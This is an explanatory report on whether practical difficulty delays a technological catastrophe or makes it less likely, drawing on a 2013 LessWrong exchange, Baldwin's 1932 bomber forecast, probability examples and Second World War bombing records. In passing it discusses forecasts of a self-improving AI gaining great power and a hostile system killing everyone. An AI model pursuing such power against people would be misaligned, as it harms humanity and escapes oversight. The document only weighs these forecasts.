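# Does difficulty only delay a technological catastrophe, or make it less likely?

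## The claim and the exchange it comes from

People who warn that a new technology could cause a disaster are often told that practical difficulties will get in the way. Parts will fail, money will run short, or somebody will invent a defence. A common reply is that such difficulties will arise but won't help much, because they affect when the disaster comes and what form it takes, but not whether it comes.

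Sometimes the reply is clearly right. Suppose a faulty valve delays a passenger's flight to Chicago by three hours, and she arrives three hours late. The fault made her less likely to arrive by noon but barely changed her chance of getting there at all. This depended on mechanics continuing to work on the valve, the airline having other aircraft if they failed, and Chicago still being worth reaching in the afternoon. If she had been flying to a noon wedding, the same delay would have defeated the purpose of the trip.

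War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, also uses a late flight to explain what the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz meant by friction. Clausewitz's example was a traveller on poor horses, trying to finish the last two stages of his day's journey as the light goes. In the magazine's account, an enemy can create conditions that increase friction, but friction itself is a relation between what people plan and what they manage to do. Clausewitz also thought that small, unforeseeable incidents add up, so that an army falls well short of its goal, which is different from reaching it late. This report uses "friction" for both delay and falling short, to mean everything that makes a plan or a technology harder, slower or less effective in practice than on paper.

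### The 2013 exchange

A short version of the reply appeared in 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had written a post about a famous failed forecast. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, said that "the bomber will always get through". He predicted that if war came, heavy bombers would devastate whole countries, and that the only protection was to threaten the same in return.

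Armstrong stressed that this belief was reasonable. Most military professionals agreed with Baldwin, and the recent trend supported his view. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series of essays on military history, describes how aircraft developed during the First World War from flimsy, unarmed artillery scouts into purpose-built bombers and fighters. Aircraft were still very limited in 1918, but extrapolating from their progress led to Baldwin's conclusion. The next war did not follow that trend. In Armstrong's account, better fighters, radar and unexpectedly resilient cities all made bombing less effective.

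Armstrong thought that hardly anybody in 1932 could have predicted radar, but he argued that people could have predicted that something would weaken the bomber, even if they had no idea what. He called the general form of this the "generalised friction" argument. Forecasts from simple models will usually meet delays, obstacles and unexpected difficulties, so events will go less smoothly than the model implies. He presented this as a claim about how well people predict, and said that it implied nothing about how hard the technology is to build.

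Armstrong wanted to test the forecast that an AI system will improve itself, rapidly gain great power and use it for its own ends. The first part of that forecast resembles what Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving artificial agents will quickly come to exceed average human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Thorstad rejects that hypothesis. Armstrong instead compared the forecast to the supply and demand curves in an economics textbook, which are too simple to be true as drawn but roughly right over the long run.

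His other examples were the failure to expand into space after the first Moon landing and the failure of early predictions about AI. He admitted that the nuclear chain reaction did what the simple model implied, and that some economic policies succeeded more than people expected. But he wrote that dramatic predictions generally fail, "either by being wrong or by being too optimistic on the timeline".

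That "or" joins forecasts that were too early, whose events are still coming, with forecasts that were wrong, whose events will never come. A list of forecasts that had failed by a certain year does not separate the two, and Armstrong's examples seem to include both. Lunar colonies, for example, are hard to classify. Another participant in the discussion maintained that engineers could have built cities on the Moon before 2000 and that governments chose not to pay for them. The engineering claim is debatable, but if it is even partly right, the colonies were stopped by a decision, which did not necessarily just delay them.

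Armstrong then conceded that Baldwin's prediction did eventually come true, in the form of the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile that flies more than 5,500 kilometres (Dodge, 2025). The interwar arguments become strong and accurate when "ICBM" replaces "bomber". This concession is why the bomber became an example for both sides.

The record of missile defence supports him on this point. During the Second World War, British defenders could shoot down the V-1, a German cruise missile, with anti-aircraft guns, and Spitfire pilots sometimes nudged one off course with a wingtip. Neither method worked against the V-2, a much faster ballistic missile. More than half a century later, according to UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, nobody had yet found a fully effective defence against ballistic missiles. This also somewhat weakens Armstrong's general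 argument. As another participant objected, if forecasters in 1932 should have expected an effective defence against the bomber, then forecasters in 1960 should have expected one against the missile, and they would have been wrong for decades.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

One commenter answered Armstrong as though he had overlooked the missile. Cities did not fall to fleets of bombers as Giulio Douhet, the Italian general and theorist of air power, had imagined, but the commenter argued that the nuclear missile now fills the same strategic role. Baldwin was therefore right that there is no defence except retaliation, and wrong only about the means and the date. The weak point had been the bombs, and even ordinary bombers would have been enough if they had carried atomic ones. The commenter noted that air forces in the Second World War regarded losing ten per cent of the aircraft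 on a raid as heavy, but a commander might well accept that loss if each raid destroyed a city.

The commenter concluded more generally from this that friction is a reason to lengthen the timescale and perhaps to look out for unexpected implementations, but that it "does not obviously decrease the overall probability".

Armstrong pointed to his paragraph about ICBMs, and the commenter admitted to having missed it. Both took it that the missile made Baldwin's prediction come true, and neither asked which prediction. Baldwin had claimed that if war came, nothing would stop the bombers and they would destroy the country. The missile made that conditional claim far more plausible than it had been in 1932, but it did not bring about the war. Another participant remarked that he could not recall anyone using an ICBM in any of the wars since its invention, and to this day no country has fired a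 nuclear-armed missile at another. So the ability that Baldwin feared arrived, late and by a different means, but the destruction of whole countries that he expected from it has not happened. Armstrong and the commenter did not settle whether it still will.

The commenter's own evidence contains a similar gap. Douhet had expected bombers to drop poison gas along with explosives and incendiaries, which would have made even the aircraft of 1940 much more deadly. Both sides considered gas, and London handed out masks. Neither side bombed the other's cities with it, which the commenter attributed to fear of retaliation in kind. The means existed and no technical obstacle stood in the way, but the feared disaster did not happen at any point in that war.

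The reply makes three claims, which people who repeat it tend to conflate: the catastrophe will come later than the simple forecast implies, it may come by another route, and it is as likely as before. The commenter wrote something weaker than the third claim. "Does not obviously decrease" only puts the burden of proof on the person who finds friction reassuring, which is hard to dispute. In argument, though, people usually use the reply to claim that difficulty makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and this stronger claim is the one worth testing.

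### Terms

The definitions below separate the parts of the claim. Their examples all concern the destruction of London from the air, as someone in 1932 might have feared it.

- The *catastrophe* is the feared large-scale harm itself, as distinct from the existence or use of the technology that could cause it. London in ruins is the catastrophe; a fleet of bombers on an airfield in Germany is not.
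- The *eventual probability* is the chance that the catastrophe ever happens, with no time limit: the chance that an attack from the air destroys London at some point, in 1940 or in 2140.
- The *probability by a date* is the chance that it happens before a stated year, for instance that an attack destroys London before 1945.
- The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. For 1938 this is the chance that London falls that year, supposing that it was still standing when the year began.
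- An *exit* is a lasting change that ends the danger before the catastrophe happens, such as a defence that reliably stops every bomber or a ban on bombing that holds for good.
- A *route* is one particular technical or political way in which the catastrophe could come about. A thousand aircraft with incendiaries are one route, and a single missile with a nuclear warhead is another.

Nearly everyone in the 2013 discussion could agree that friction lowers the probability of a catastrophe by a given date. If the bomber of 1940 performs worse than forecast, London is more likely to be standing in 1945. The dispute is about the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, and confusing the two probabilities can make friction look more or less comforting than it is.

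### Why "just as likely" does not follow

"Later" and "by another route" describe when and how the catastrophe would come if it did, so they don't by themselves show that it is "just as likely" to come. Two small calculations with invented numbers show how some parts of the claim can be true while others are false.

Take delay first. Suppose that a state needs ten years to build a weapon, that it never gives up, and that it will certainly use the weapon as soon as it is ready, unless a durable international ban comes first. Suppose also that such a ban has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in each year that has not yet seen one. The catastrophe then happens only if ten years pass without a ban, and the chance of that is

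$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

Now let friction stretch the work to thirty years and change nothing else. The builders are as determined as before, and their weapon works as well. The chance becomes

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

Friction only caused a delay, but the eventual probability fell from 82 to 55 per cent because the delay allowed twenty more years for a ban. If the yearly chance of a ban is zero, both figures become 100 per cent and the commenter is right. So the same delay can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the yearly chance of a ban, which has nothing to do with how hard the weapon is to build.

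The second case concerns routes. Suppose that one route to the catastrophe has an 80 per cent chance of success, and that if it fails a second route remains, with a 50 per cent chance. The eventual probability is

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

If an obstacle closes the first route entirely, only the second is left, and the figure drops to 0.5. An observer who later saw the catastrophe arrive by the second route might well conclude that the obstacle had only diverted it. The observer would be right about that one history, but across all the ways things could have gone, the obstacle prevented many catastrophes. People who argue from the bomber and the missile are in roughly the same position, because they look back from a world in which a second route did open.

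It would also be a mistake to assume that friction always makes the eventual catastrophe less likely or smaller. A replacement may be worse than what it replaces. A nuclear missile, for example, could damage a country in ways that no fleet of 1932 could have.

### What the reply has to assume

Given these examples, the reply needs roughly three premises to show that difficulty changes only when a technological catastrophe happens and by what means.

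Premise 1: The builders persist until the obstacle gives way.

Premise 2: If an obstacle blocks one route for good, another route replaces it.

Premise 3: Nothing ends the danger first; that is, no exit comes before the catastrophe.

"Builders" should stay a broad term, because the premises do not require anyone to intend the catastrophe. It covers a state with a weapons programme, a group that wants to cause harm, and a company that wants a useful product and would be horrified by the result.

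The three are not equally important. The first two can partly substitute for each other. If builders always wear an obstacle down, nobody needs a second route. If an equally good second route is always open, it hardly matters that the builders abandoned the first, as long as somebody keeps trying. Neither can substitute for the third. In the example of the ban, the builders never gave up and their route stayed open, but the eventual probability still fell by one third. All three are also matters of degree. Builders may persist for ten years but not for fifty, or a second route may be open to far fewer people. In such cases, difficulty removes part of the danger and delays the rest.

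## Obstacles in the world and errors in the forecast

The word "friction" can mean an obstacle that slows or stops events, such as mud on a road, or a forecaster's failure to account for that obstacle. The two often occur together, but they support different conclusions about whether a catastrophe will happen.

In *On War*, Clausewitz used "friction" for both obstacles in the world and errors in the forecast. He compared acting in war to walking in water, where even simple movements are hard. The water is an obstacle in the world, and it slows a man whether or not he expected it. But Clausewitz also wrote that friction distinguishes real war from "War on paper". In that sense, friction is the difference between events and someone's idea of them.

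His examples are mostly small. In theory, a battalion is a single disciplined body that carries out its commander's orders, but in practice it consists of many men, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Fog stops a report from reaching the general. Rain makes one unit late by turning a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. The same rain softens the ground, so the cavalry gets stuck and its charge fails.

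Clausewitz wanted generals to know about friction so that they could overcome it where possible and otherwise not expect too much precision. This knowledge improves a general's forecast but doesn't by itself remove the obstacles. An obstacle is therefore a reason to revise a forecast only if the forecaster hasn't already allowed for it. If an engineer predicts a weapon by 2040 and has included ten years for technical trouble, those ten years are no reason to change the date to 2050.

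He also thought that a powerful will could overcome friction but would damage the machine, since it "crushes the obstacles, but certainly the machine along with them". So even if builders persist until the obstacle gives way, they may end up with something much weaker than they had planned.

### Opposition and noise

Armstrong's generalised friction argument is mainly about errors in forecasts, since it is a claim about how well people predict. But the first of his two reasons for those errors, human opposition, is also an obstacle in the world. Bomber fleets seemed invincible to forecasters who had not considered how many clever people were trying to counter them. Armstrong thought the bomber's strength depended on a particular strategic situation, and that people with good reason to change that situation would probably find a way.

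Unlike mud, opponents react to the bomber, working harder against it the more dangerous it looks. If they lose interest or run out of money, the obstacle shrinks.

One participant in the 2013 discussion suspected hindsight, arguing that it would have been just as easy to say in 1932 that bombers were the best way to wage war, so governments would obviously spend heavily on improving them. This seems right as far as it goes. Clever people will work on both sides, so a forecaster can't predict which side will win from that fact alone.

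Defenders' forecasts can also fail. Another participant gave the example of BD+, a system that film studios used to stop people copying Blu-ray discs. One analyst expected it to hold for ten years, but programmers began to get round it in November 2007, the month after the first discs with BD+ went on sale. The generalised friction argument therefore also applies to a forecast that a defence will work.

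Armstrong's second reason was noise, meaning all the details a simple model leaves out. A forecast of self-improving AI, for instance, omits almost everything about the actual machines and the people around them. Some of these details will affect the outcome, and the forecaster cannot say in advance which ones.

He contrasted this with the nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The reaction grows if, on average, more than one neutron from each split causes another. Armstrong thought that experts had been much too willing to dismiss this possibility using unsound rules of thumb. Physicists had a tested theory of what would happen, and it left little room for surprises. The forecast about bombers had no comparable support and relied on a recent trend in aircraft and guesses about how civilians would behave.

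The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a stronger version of this contrast in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It pointed out that many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. To bet well, a person had to examine the physics and engineering. MIRI accepted that seeming crankish is some evidence against an idea, but held that the arguments themselves matter more.

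The example is persuasive partly because everyone knows how it ended. Someone who bet against every flying machine of the nineteenth century would have won far more often than they lost. The track record of similar forecasts is useful when nobody can tell from the arguments which forecast is the exception, but it matters much less when a theory has passed independent tests, as the physics of fission had.

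A forecaster who only partly trusts a model can combine these considerations. Suppose that a model implies a 95 per cent eventual probability of some catastrophe. The forecaster gives the model a 70 per cent chance of being sound, and would put the eventual probability at 40 per cent if it is not. The overall figure is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.4 \approx 0.79.$$

Doubt about the model has lowered the eventual probability from 95 to 79 per cent, although nobody has found a new obstacle. This partly answers the commenter who wrote that friction does not obviously decrease the overall probability. If friction means that models are unreliable, it lowers a probability that was close to certainty, but it also raises one that was close to zero. If the model had implied 5 per cent and everything else were the same, the overall figure would be about 16 per cent. Someone who dismisses a danger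 because of a simple model should therefore be less confident too.

### Surprises in both directions

Armstrong's word "friction" suggests that surprises hold things back. One commenter objected that when intelligent agents are involved, surprises can also help. The commenter imagined an observer who had watched life evolve slowly for a billion years and then saw the first large-brained hominids. This observer might estimate that brains would work a thousand times as efficiently as evolution, then add that surely not everything would go as expected. That doubt would justify widening the range of likely outcomes, but not only downwards. Humans sought out and exploited the most favourable opportunities, so the surprises were not a random sample.

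A "favourable" surprise here is one that favours the event, even if the event is a catastrophe and the surprise is bad news for anyone worried about it.

One answer was that favourable surprises would hardly matter in the most extreme AI forecasts, because a hostile system that improves itself to overwhelming power would kill everyone whether it took five minutes or thirty. Somebody replied that a favourable surprise might instead allow this process to begin from a less capable system, so the danger would arrive earlier, when people were less prepared. Armstrong accepted the point but maintained that most noise is negative. Random changes to the Earth's ecosystem, for example, might create great opportunities but would more likely harm people.

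The ecosystem example is a good argument about random changes. The objection, however, was about changes that somebody selects. Suppose that ten groups each try a different way of building something, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. Any particular group will probably fail, and a forecaster who examined only its plan would be right to expect trouble. But the chance that at least one group succeeds is

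$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Armstrong seems right that changes usually hurt a detailed plan, because such a plan depends on many things going well. The commenter seems right about whether anybody will reach the goal by any means, and the eventual probability of a catastrophe depends more on that question, especially when many people are trying and can copy whatever works. But the calculation assumes that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. If all ten groups need the same scarce material, one obstacle can stop all of them.

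### What a quiet period tells a forecaster

In the previous section's ban example, delay lowered the eventual probability by allowing more time for an exit. Delay can also lower that probability without an exit, because the absence of the event is evidence that it may never come.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an event will come within the next 80 years, with every year equally likely, and a 20 per cent chance that it will never come. Forty years then pass without the event. At the start, the forecaster had put 40 per cent on the first forty years, 40 per cent on the second forty and 20 per cent on "never". The quiet years eliminate the first possibility, and the eventual probability becomes

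$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.2} \approx 0.67.$$

The chance that the event comes in the next ten years has meanwhile gone up. It was 10 per cent for the first decade, and it is now

$$\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.17.$$

The forecaster should now be less confident that the event will ever happen, but more worried about the coming decade. These changes are compatible because the remaining probability is spread over fewer decades.

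Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how people reason about such cases. Their main example had the same numbers. An assistant puts a letter in one of a desk's eight drawers 80 per cent of the time and leaves it somewhere else 20 per cent of the time. Somebody opens the drawers one by one. If the initial probability that the letter is in the desk is $L_0$, there are $n$ drawers, and the first $i$ are empty, then the chance that the letter is in the desk at all is

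$$L_i = \frac{L_0\,(n-i)}{n - iL_0},$$

and the chance that it is in the next drawer is

$$S_i = \frac{L_0}{n - iL_0}.$$

After four of the eight drawers have turned out to be empty, the chance that the object is in one of the remaining drawers is 67 per cent and the chance that it is in the next one is 17 per cent, as in the example of the forty quiet years. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33 per cent, because the only drawer left is also the next one.

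Falk and colleagues gave such problems to 61 university and high-school students. Each student answered one question about the long-term chance and one about the short-term chance. One question was about the desk, and the other was about a bus stop where the last bus might already have gone. Thirty-five recognised that the long-term chance falls and 27 that the short-term chance rises, but only 12 recognised both. Nobody who had to give numbers got all three right on either question.

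Their mistakes resemble common mistakes about technology. In 43 of the 122 answers, students kept the long-term chance fixed. One of them wrote that the probability of the letter being in the desk "is 80%, and that's it!" This is very close to saying that a delayed catastrophe is as likely as ever. In another 38 answers, students kept the chance for each drawer at its original value. After four empty drawers, a student who reasons this way would put the long-term chance at 40 per cent instead of 67. People make the same mistake when they assume that each quiet decade removes a fixed share of the danger, which reassures them more than it should.

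More students answered correctly when Falk and colleagues changed the desk to one with ten drawers, two of them locked. The letter was equally likely to be in any of the ten, and 18 of 54 students gave correct answers. The locked drawers represent the possibility that the search will never succeed. They are two of the ten possible locations at first, but two of the remaining six after four drawers turn out to be empty.

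The long-term chance stays constant only if the forecaster was certain at the start. Falk and colleagues mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each bust broken without revealing the pearl makes the next one more promising to him, and no number of failures makes him doubt his theory. Someone equally sure that a catastrophe is coming can reasonably treat every quiet year as mere delay, but only because they assumed from the start that it would come.

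The calculation also changes if the forecaster knew in advance why the years would be quiet. Suppose the forecaster knew at the start that an obstacle would prevent the event for forty years and then disappear, after which the original 80-year forecast would apply. The forecaster would then expect forty quiet years, so they would provide no evidence, and the eventual probability would still be 80 per cent.

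Usually people know less than this. Suppose the forecaster had thought it equally likely that there was such an obstacle and that there was none. Of the original 80 per cent, half belongs to the case without the obstacle, and forty quiet years eliminate half of that, leaving 20 per cent. The 40 per cent that belongs to the case with the obstacle is untouched, and so is the 20 per cent on "never". The eventual probability is

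$$\frac{0.2 + 0.4}{0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2} = 0.75.$$

A sceptic who points to a known temporary obstacle therefore makes the quiet years less reassuring, because the obstacle explains them.

These results also depend on the assumption that the event is equally likely in every year up to a fixed limit. If it instead had a constant hazard rate and no limit, with some chance that it would never happen, the probability of it happening in the next decade would fall with each year that passed without it.

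### Do failed forecasts come true later?

The weight given to "never" should depend partly on how past forecasts turned out. If almost every failed forecast of a technology came true a few decades late, delay would be poor evidence that the next one will never come true.

In individual cases, it is hard to judge whether a predicted technology is late or will never arrive. Researchers have hoped for fusion power since the 1950s, and no power station sells electricity from it yet. But work continues, and someone reviewing the early forecasts in 2100 may well conclude that fusion was only delayed. The outcome for space settlement depends even more on people's decisions, because somebody would have to start funding it again.

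*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, contains the best-known list of technology forecasts that has since been scored. It names one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, and more than 55 to 60 per cent of the innovations did not occur in the twentieth century. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation, evaluated the book again and found Albright's method reasonable enough that repeating his work would add little.

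This is a poor result for forecasts that two prominent futurists had called very likely. But the list had a deadline, so we cannot tell from the score how many of the missing innovations were just late.

Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, looked back at the same institute's forecasts and described different kinds of failure. Nobody had built undersea colonies. Automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, but Kay thought people did not want them. That judgement now looks less secure, since online shops have taken over much of what department stores did. Whether the forecast was wrong, or came true late and in a different form, depends on how literally one reads "automated department store". The same problem arises when people say the missile fulfilled the forecast about the bomber, because a loose enough reading turns many failures into delays.

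Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, provides better evidence about delays. He compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Even the most recent predictions were about 35 years old, but fewer than half of the total had come true or were in the process of doing so. This counts against the idea that failed forecasts are usually just early, although some may have come true after 1976.

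However, his result does not show that obstacles usually prevent predicted changes. The predictions included some of no change, and these were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. If friction were the main source of error, predictions of no change should have been more accurate. Wise also found that expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, which suggests that the experts often did not know which details they had left out.

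Other reviews find that forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but gives wireless telephones and computers as exceptions that surprised even some of their inventors and promoters. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found that integration technologies fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while the spread of the internet greatly exceeded them in the 1990s. Kay likewise thought that someone in 1966 who projected past trends forward would have expected too much in almost every field and too little in electronics.

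Albright concluded from his review that forecasters should look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, where growing capability allows more complex uses and falling costs let more people contribute. A missed deadline is more likely to mean only a delay when such a trend exists, because each year the next attempt becomes cheaper.

Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This matters for catastrophes because they are effects, which depend on what people do with a technology and how others respond, as well as on whether it works. A forecaster can therefore be right that a weapon will exist and still have little idea what will follow from it. Baldwin's forecast was mainly about effects, because bombers already existed in 1932.

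## The bomber from 1932 to the nuclear missile

Both sides of the 2013 exchange relied on a short summary of Baldwin's prediction. His speech is more complicated, and the remedy he proposed differs from the one people usually attribute to him.

Baldwin spoke on 10 November 1932, the eve of Armistice Day, at the end of a House of Commons debate on disarmament. Airminded (2007), a historian's blog that transcribed the speech, notes that he then held a post with no major duties but led the party with by far the most seats in the governing coalition.

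According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Baldwin argued that in the next war aircraft could bomb any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes. He expected bombers to fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of one large town would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air. If cloud and fog filled that space, no practical number of fighters would have much chance of finding the attackers. He concluded that the bomber would always get through and that "the only defence is in offence", by which he meant killing more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy.

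Baldwin thought that fear of bombing was much more likely to make countries arm than to keep them from war, although people often read him as recommending deterrence. He rejected most of the proposals under discussion at the disarmament conference in Geneva. He thought that if a treaty limited the size of aircraft, scientists would invent a bomb the size of a walnut that was as powerful as a big one. A ban on bombing would fail in wartime, he argued, because a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has. He favoured abolishing air forces altogether. Since airliners could also carry bombs, this would work only if governments found some way to control civil aviation, and he wanted the countries with air forces to investigate whether this was possible.

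Baldwin's speech contains early versions of all three premises. The desperate man persists, the walnut bomb and the airliner are replacement routes, and there is no obvious exit because, he said, mankind had never gone back on a new invention. But he also said that mankind had resolved not to use some instruments because they were so terrible, and that he knew of at least three inventions proposed for the last war but never used. He said bombing would stop if young men came to feel the same about it, but moments later he predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation.

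Baldwin's remedy made little progress. The Spectator (1932) complained that he had left his practical argument unresolved, and asked whether he meant to abolish flying. A week after the speech, the government proposed studying whether international control of civil aviation was feasible. By the following March, Baldwin was assuring a member of parliament that such control must not hamper the development of aviation (Hansard, 1933). The conference never agreed on a scheme.

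The maxim stayed in use after the remedy was dropped. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which neither side questioned whether the maxim was true. Baldwin used it to argue for matching other countries' air forces, and the Labour opposition used it to argue that air forces were futile.

### The expected deaths and the actual deaths

To prepare for the attacks people feared, British officials had to estimate how many hospital beds and coffins they would need. Titmuss (1950) traced the origin of these estimates in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy. In 1924 the Air Staff assumed, based on German raids in 1917 and 1918, that each ton of bombs would cause fifty casualties, dead and injured together. As estimates of the tonnage Germany could drop rose, officials multiplied the new figures by fifty. By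 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the multiplier came from, but they kept using it.

That year the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. Another department then raised the estimated casualties per ton of bombs to seventy-two, because 42 tons had reportedly caused 3,000 in Barcelona in March 1938. A group of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant three to four million cases in the first six months.

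Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* (1950), a later chapter of the same history, compares these forecasts with what happened.

| | Forecast before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in night raids on large cities |
| Bombs dropped on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than this from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
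| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | About 175,000 by May 1944 |
| Other houses damaged | 1 to 2 million in the first year | About 3 million by May 1944, counting some more than once |

The forecasters made two errors about deaths. One was to overestimate how many people each ton of bombs would kill. At fifty casualties per ton, the forecast 1.8 million casualties would have taken 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped nearly twice that on Britain during the war, about 71,000 tons, but killed a tenth as many people as forecast. Titmuss found that a ton of high explosive killed four or five people in night raids on large cities, whereas the forecasts implied about seventeen to twenty-four.

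Officials also misjudged how quickly and how accurately the bombs would fall. If all 36,000 tons had fallen on large cities and killed people at the rate Titmuss found, roughly 160,000 people would have died. That would have been a disaster, but a much smaller one than officials expected. In fact Germany spread its bombs over five years, and many fell on places with few people.

Simple models of bombing exaggerated one kind of harm, but they also missed much of another. Planners underestimated how many homes a ton of bombs would damage, and the number of homeless people surprised them. Bombing drove about thirty-five people from their homes for every civilian it killed.

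Titmuss attributed the gap in casualties partly to the government's measures to protect civilians, and partly to poor research and an exaggerated view of German strength. Germany's mass raids on London began in September 1940, a year later than planners had feared. He thought that if they had come at the outbreak of war and with the expected force, the fear of public panic might not have looked so mistaken. Britain never experienced the attack its planners had imagined, so its experience does not fully test their forecast of how people would react.

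### Why bombing achieved less than expected

Radar undermined an important assumption in Baldwin's reasoning, that defenders would have to search the sky. In February 1935 British scientists showed that they could detect an aircraft miles away by the radio waves it reflected, and by 1940 a chain of coastal radar stations could detect approaching formations.

The stations would have been much less useful without a system for acting on what they detected. Operators telephoned the readings to a central room at the headquarters of Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended Britain. Staff there combined the readings into one picture and passed it to regional operations rooms, which also received reports from observers on the ground. Controllers then directed squadrons towards the raid by radio. Fighters could therefore wait on their airfields until there was a raid to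 intercept, instead of patrolling in search of bombers.

This worked much better by day than by night. When the German air force turned mainly to night bombing in the autumn of 1940, fighter pilots could seldom find a bomber in the dark, even after a controller had guided them close to it. Most of the bombers reached Britain and returned. Baldwin's sentence was nearly true that winter, but the country survived because the bombers that got through did much less harm than he had expected. This supports the commenter who blamed the bombs rather than the idea of the bomber.

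Crews also had great difficulty finding and hitting their targets, which limited the damage they could do whatever the defenders did. In August 1941 a civil servant, D. M. Butt, reported on several hundred photographs taken during British night raids. Among the crews who claimed to have attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the figure was one in ten. *The Blitz*, a short account of the bombing of Britain, says that British raids killed about 950 people in Germany in 1940 and 4,000 in 1941. German raids killed 41,480 in Britain between September 1940 and May 1941.

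Cities and factories also proved harder to disable than theorists had expected. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry at the end of the war, found that German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944, even as the bombing grew heavier. German industry had begun with spare capacity, and machine tools often survived when the roof above them was destroyed. But the survey also found that later attacks on synthetic oil plants and railways did enormous damage to the German economy. By then the Allies had long-range escort fighters and control of the air. Difficulty mostly delayed the narrower aim of disabling the economy.

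According to an introduction to *The Air Threat*, a reprint of Baldwin's speech, he was right at the time, because nobody yet had an effective defence against air attack. That is fair, but some of his contemporaries were less fatalistic. In March 1933 the Wairarapa Age, a New Zealand newspaper, reported Winston Churchill's complaint that the speech had caused alarm without offering guidance. Churchill wanted Britain to concentrate on air defence "with great vigour".

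Evidence about the bombs themselves was also available before the war. Haldane (1938) wrote in *ARP*, a book on air-raid precautions, that raids he had witnessed in Spain had largely changed his views on the relative danger of explosive and incendiary bombs, and on what defences could do. This change is significant because Haldane, a biologist, had served on a cabinet committee on air defence.

A careful forecaster in 1932 could therefore have doubted a casualty figure based on a few raids in the previous war, but could hardly have foreseen radar. They could not have foreseen the atomic bomb either, because James Chadwick had announced the discovery of the neutron only that February, and nobody discovered that neutrons could split uranium until the end of 1938. Someone who predicted that an unknown development would weaken the bomber would have seemed right in 1940 because of radar, but wrong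 in 1945 because of the atomic bomb.

### What the atomic bomb did to the loss rate

Simple arithmetic supports the commenter's point about ten per cent losses. Suppose that defenders shoot down that share of the bombers on each raid. The chance that a particular aircraft survives thirty raids is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04.$$

Now suppose that an air force begins with 100 aircraft, gets no replacements, and loses a tenth of the remaining force before it can bomb on each raid. Ninety aircraft reach the target on the first raid, 81 on the second, and so on. If it continues until nothing is left, the whole force will deliver about

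$$90 + 81 + 72.9 + \cdots = 900$$

loads. At four tons per load, that is 3,600 tons, or about a twentieth of what Germany dropped on Britain. The air force has destroyed itself to do damage that Britain could absorb.

Real air forces replaced their losses, but a terrible number of aircrew died. Bomber Command, the part of the RAF that attacked Germany, lost 95 of the 795 aircraft it sent to Nuremberg on the night of 30 March 1944, or 12 per cent. Its average loss rate was far lower, but 55,573 of its roughly 125,000 aircrew (44 per cent) died during the war. A conventional bombing campaign takes many raids to have much effect, so even fairly small losses on each raid can defeat it.

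If each of the 100 aircraft carries an atomic bomb, ninety bombs fall on the first raid. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons of high explosive, so the attacker does not need a second raid. The defender now has to stop essentially every aircraft. If each aircraft's fate is independent of the others, and $p$ is the chance of stopping any one of them, then an even chance of stopping all 100 requires

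$$p^{100} = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.993.$$

Stopping 10 per cent of attacking bombers would once have been a success, but if they carried atomic bombs, a defender who stopped 99 per cent would probably still lose at least one city.

So the commenter was right that fighters and radar were not a lasting answer. But the calculation also supports an objection to how people use this history. Baldwin argued that bombers would get through because nobody could find them in the clouds, and radar largely defeated that argument. His conclusion became plausible again because of a separate invention, the nuclear warhead, which came from a discovery in physics, not from efforts to fix the bomber's problems. Baldwin came closest to anticipating the warhead with his walnut-sized bomb.

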